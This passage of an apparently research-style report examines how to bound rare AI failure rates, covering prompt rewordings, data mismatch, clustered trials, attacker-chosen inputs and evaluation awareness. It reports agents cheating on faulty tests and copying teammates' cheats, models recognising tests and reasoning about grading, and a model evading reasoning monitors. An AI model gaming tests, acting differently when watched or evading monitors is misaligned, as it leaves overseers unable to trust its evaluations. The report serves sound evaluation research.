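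Small differences in those frequencies can matter a lot, because a harmless rewording can change p(c) by orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Angell and colleagues' estimate for Llama-3.1-8B was 1.3 in 10 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst of 25 rewordings. If one user in 1,000 used the worst rewording and the rest used the original, the average would be about 2.8 in 10,000, more than 2,000 times the estimate for the original wording.

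The choice of population also affects comparisons between models. Eshra and colleagues measured how often two models run past 20,000 tokens on two sets of artificial prompts, each defined by a different small language model. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B did so 55 times as often as Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning on one set and 13 times as often on the other. Eshra and colleagues call their figures "controlled reference measures, not … estimates of deployment prevalence".

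#### Public and private conversations

Sheahan and Carroll measured how much accuracy outside evaluators lose by using WildChat instead of a company's private conversations. For 95% of their WildChat forecasts for five OpenAI models, the real rate was within a factor of 11 of the forecast (1.04 orders of magnitude). The forecast errors were 1.86 times as large as those from simulations based on a model's own traffic. If future errors are similar, a WildChat estimate of one in 100,000 is compatible with a real rate of about one in 9,000.

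The forecasts were much worse for behaviour connected with AI agents, such as lying about tool use or promising to work in the background. Multiplicative errors for these six categories were about 37 times larger than for the others, which is consistent with the factor of 11 only if a few forecasts missed by much larger factors. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations in the sample contain at most two user messages, so they provide few examples of the long tasks people now give agents. The real traffic in the comparison came from ChatGPT, where such tasks are less common than in Codex, so the study doesn't show how well WildChat would represent a coding agent's traffic.

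Public data were somewhat useful for comparing models. Williams and colleagues report that using WildChat data to choose between two models identified the better one for a given kind of misbehaviour 63.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

Private data become outdated too. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during a single model's deployment than from one model to the next. Changes to the models' hidden instructions may explain some of this. A published failure rate should therefore include the dates of the traffic used to measure it.

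#### What a tester can bound

If the failure rate in the test is p, and no input is more than k times as common in deployment as in the test, the deployed failure rate is at most kp. For example, if p is one in a million and k is 10, the deployed rate is at most 10 in a million. A developer can check this condition for broad groups of inputs, such as languages or subjects, but not for every wording that users might choose.

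The test places no limit on the failure rate for inputs it leaves out. Let η be the share of deployed uses that fall outside the tested population. Even if the system never fails on the tested population, its overall failure rate could be as high as η. To support a bound of one in a million without further assumptions, the tested population would have to include all but one in a million deployed uses. Williams and colleagues left out every conversation with an attached file. If 2% of ChatGPT's conversations had attachments, the study's data could not rule out a failure rate of 2% across all conversations.

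A developer can close this gap by testing the excluded traffic separately. This doesn't work for future uses, because a new tool or a more capable model may lead people to make requests that aren't in any existing record. The developer can measure η after release, but any value chosen before then is an assumption.

### Failures that come in clusters

The rule of three assumes independent trials. If many trials come from the same user or task, they provide less information than the same number of independent ones. For clusters of m trials each, the usual formula for the effective sample size is

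n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between two trials in the same cluster. When ρ is zero, the clusters don't matter. When ρ is 1, each cluster is worth one trial.

The 120,000 coding tasks that Williams and colleagues took from OpenAI's employees could support a bound of 2.5 failures per 100,000 tasks if the tasks were independent. If they instead came from 3,000 employees with 40 tasks each, and ρ was 0.1, the effective sample size would be about 24,500 and the bound would rise to about 12 per 100,000. Clustering is much less of a problem for ordinary ChatGPT traffic, because a random sample of 200,000 messages from billions will rarely contain many from one person.

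A tester can't estimate ρ from a test with no failures, because there are none to compare. The tester can use the value of ρ for a more common failure, or avoid needing ρ by counting clusters instead of tasks. If 40 tasks from each of 3,000 independently chosen employees produced no failures, then, with 95% confidence, at most one in 1,000 such batches contains a failure. The failure rate per task can't be higher than the rate per batch, so the same bound applies to it. This bound is weak, but it requires no assumption about how one employee's tasks are related.

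#### Agents that copy one another

Dependence can also raise the failure rate itself. Vaid gave AI agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code could not pass, and told them not to cheat. With OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, 7% of agents cheated when working alone, compared with 94% when they could see that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat. Testing only single agents would have missed most of the risk.

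Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the code that six neighbours had written in the previous round, and one planted agent in each network always cheated. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

The difference between 44% and 2% reflects more than copying. On the first problem, 11% of agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, but the planted cheater's six neighbours made up only about 3% of the agents under study. Some agents probably cheated because they saw honest neighbours fail. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, and none did when the record was empty. The problem also mattered, since none of the 3,055 agents given the second problem cheated. The experiments in which Vaid controlled what each agent saw, such as the one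 that produced the 94%, are better evidence for copying.

Catching a failure may not stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. But 172 agents then saw a cheat, nearly always labelled as rejected, and 59 of them cheated too. Warnings from honest agents worked better. On the first problem, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds in networks with warnings, compared with 30% in networks without them.

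A simple model shows what copying could do to a rare failure. Suppose an agent starts to fail on its own with probability p₀, and each failure causes R further failures on average. If R is below 1, the total failure rate is

p₀/(1 − R)

With p₀ at one in a million, the total is 2 in a million when R is 0.5 and 10 in a million when R is 0.9. If R is 1 or more, failures can keep spreading until no agents are left to affect, and p₀ is a poor predictor of the total.

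R depends on the model and on what agents can see. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never cheated. All of Vaid's experiments involved programming problems with a faulty test, so they don't show whether a one-in-a-million failure would spread in the same way. A developer can measure copying by planting a failure in a team of agents and counting how many other agents copy it. To bound the total rate directly, the developer would have to treat each team run as one trial. A bound of one failure in a million team runs would then take 3 million team runs without a failure.

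### Inputs chosen by an attacker

An average failure rate describes inputs that arrive at random. An attacker looks for the input with the highest p(c) and can use it repeatedly. The average limits p(c) only through how common the input is:

p(c) ≤ p/π(c)

If p is one in a million, the system can fail on an input that makes up 1% of traffic at most once in every 10,000 times that input appears. It could fail every time on an input that makes up a millionth of traffic or less.

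Finding such an input may take little effort. For example, one of 25 rewordings raised Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. If both estimates are right, an attacker who tried all 26 wordings ten times each would send 260 messages and have at least an 88% chance of success. Reaching the same chance with the original wording alone would take more than 2 million messages. Angell and colleagues point out that many automated attacks try only one output per prompt and could succeed with fewer prompts by repeating each one.

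Attacks can also account for most of the average failure rate. Suppose ordinary uses fail once in a million times, and one use in 100,000 is an attack that succeeds 20% of the time. The attacks add 2 failures per million uses, twice as many as the ordinary uses produce. If the attack becomes more popular, the failure rate rises even if the model doesn't change.

A tester can measure the success rate of a specified attack by treating each complete attack as one trial. If 3,000 independent attacks of 260 messages each (780,000 messages in total) all fail, the tester can be 95% confident that at most one in 1,000 such attacks succeeds. This bound applies only to that attack method with that message budget, and an attacker can switch to another. Forecasts of the worst query in a random sample don't account for this, because an attacker who learns from each answer may find inputs that random sampling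 would almost never produce. No sampling test can bound the success of every possible attack, so a claim that no attack will work has to rest on an assumption about what attackers will try.

### Tests that the model recognises

A model might avoid a failure because it recognises that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues showed complete conversations to GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. In every group of traditional tests, the model labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the runs as tests. It gave the same label to only 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations, often because users were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. OpenAI reports a rate of 5.1% for the replayed conversations in Deployment Simulation.

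These figures show that traditional tests contain obvious clues, such as exam-style questions, but not that the model used them. Williams and colleagues therefore looked for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how a model will be graded or monitored. It appeared in 62% and 76% of runs in the two groups of alignment tests and in 0.12% of real conversations. According to a separate monitor, this reasoning affected the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated deployments.

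More recent models raise the same concern. According to Forkast, the safety organisation Apollo Research found signs that GPT-6 Astra had detected that it was being tested in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) as finding that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting evaluations. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

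To see what recognition does to an upper bound, suppose a model recognises a share t of the trials as tests and never fails in those. Only the remaining trials provide evidence about real use. After n clean trials, the 95% upper bound becomes

3/((1 − t)n)

| Share of trials recognised | Upper bound after 3 million clean trials |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0 in a million |
| 5.1% | 1.05 in a million |
| 41.1% | 1.7 in a million |
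| 98.9% | 91 in a million |
| 100% | No bound |

The calculation assumes that the unrecognised trials are otherwise typical of real use, but they may not be. If a model recognises every dangerous request as a test and no harmless one, t could be small even though the test provides no evidence about dangerous requests.

The tester also has to know t. Counting the runs in which a model mentions a test gives only a lower limit on t, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. OpenAI warns that metagaming may not remain visible in a model's reasoning as training continues. The similar rates for real and simulated conversations are encouraging, but they are averages, so they can't rule out a clue that affects behaviour in only one conversation in a million.

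After release, a developer can compare failure rates in testing and in use to measure the combined effect of the model recognising tests and other differences between the two settings. This works only for failures common enough to appear in both. For rarer failures, the developer has to assume that the model behaves the same way whether or not it recognises a test. In September 2026, OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider that result alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

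### Combining the errors

A developer can include several of these errors in one upper bound. Suppose the trials are independent, the judge catches a share s of failures, the model recognises a share t of the trials, and a share η of real use lies outside the tested population. If the judge's misses have nothing to do with the model's recognition of tests, the bound after n clean trials is approximately

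3/(n·s·(1 − t)) + η

A hypothetical test has 3 million trials with no detected failures. Its judge catches 60% of failures, the model recognises 41.1% of trials as tests, and one use in 100,000 falls outside the tested population. The trial count alone appears to support a bound of one failure in a million uses, but correcting for the other three factors raises it to about 12.8 in a million. At ChatGPT's 2025 volume, that is about 32,000 failures a day instead of 2,500. Doubling the number of trials would lower the bound only to 11.4 in a million, because 10 in a million comes from uses that the test never included.
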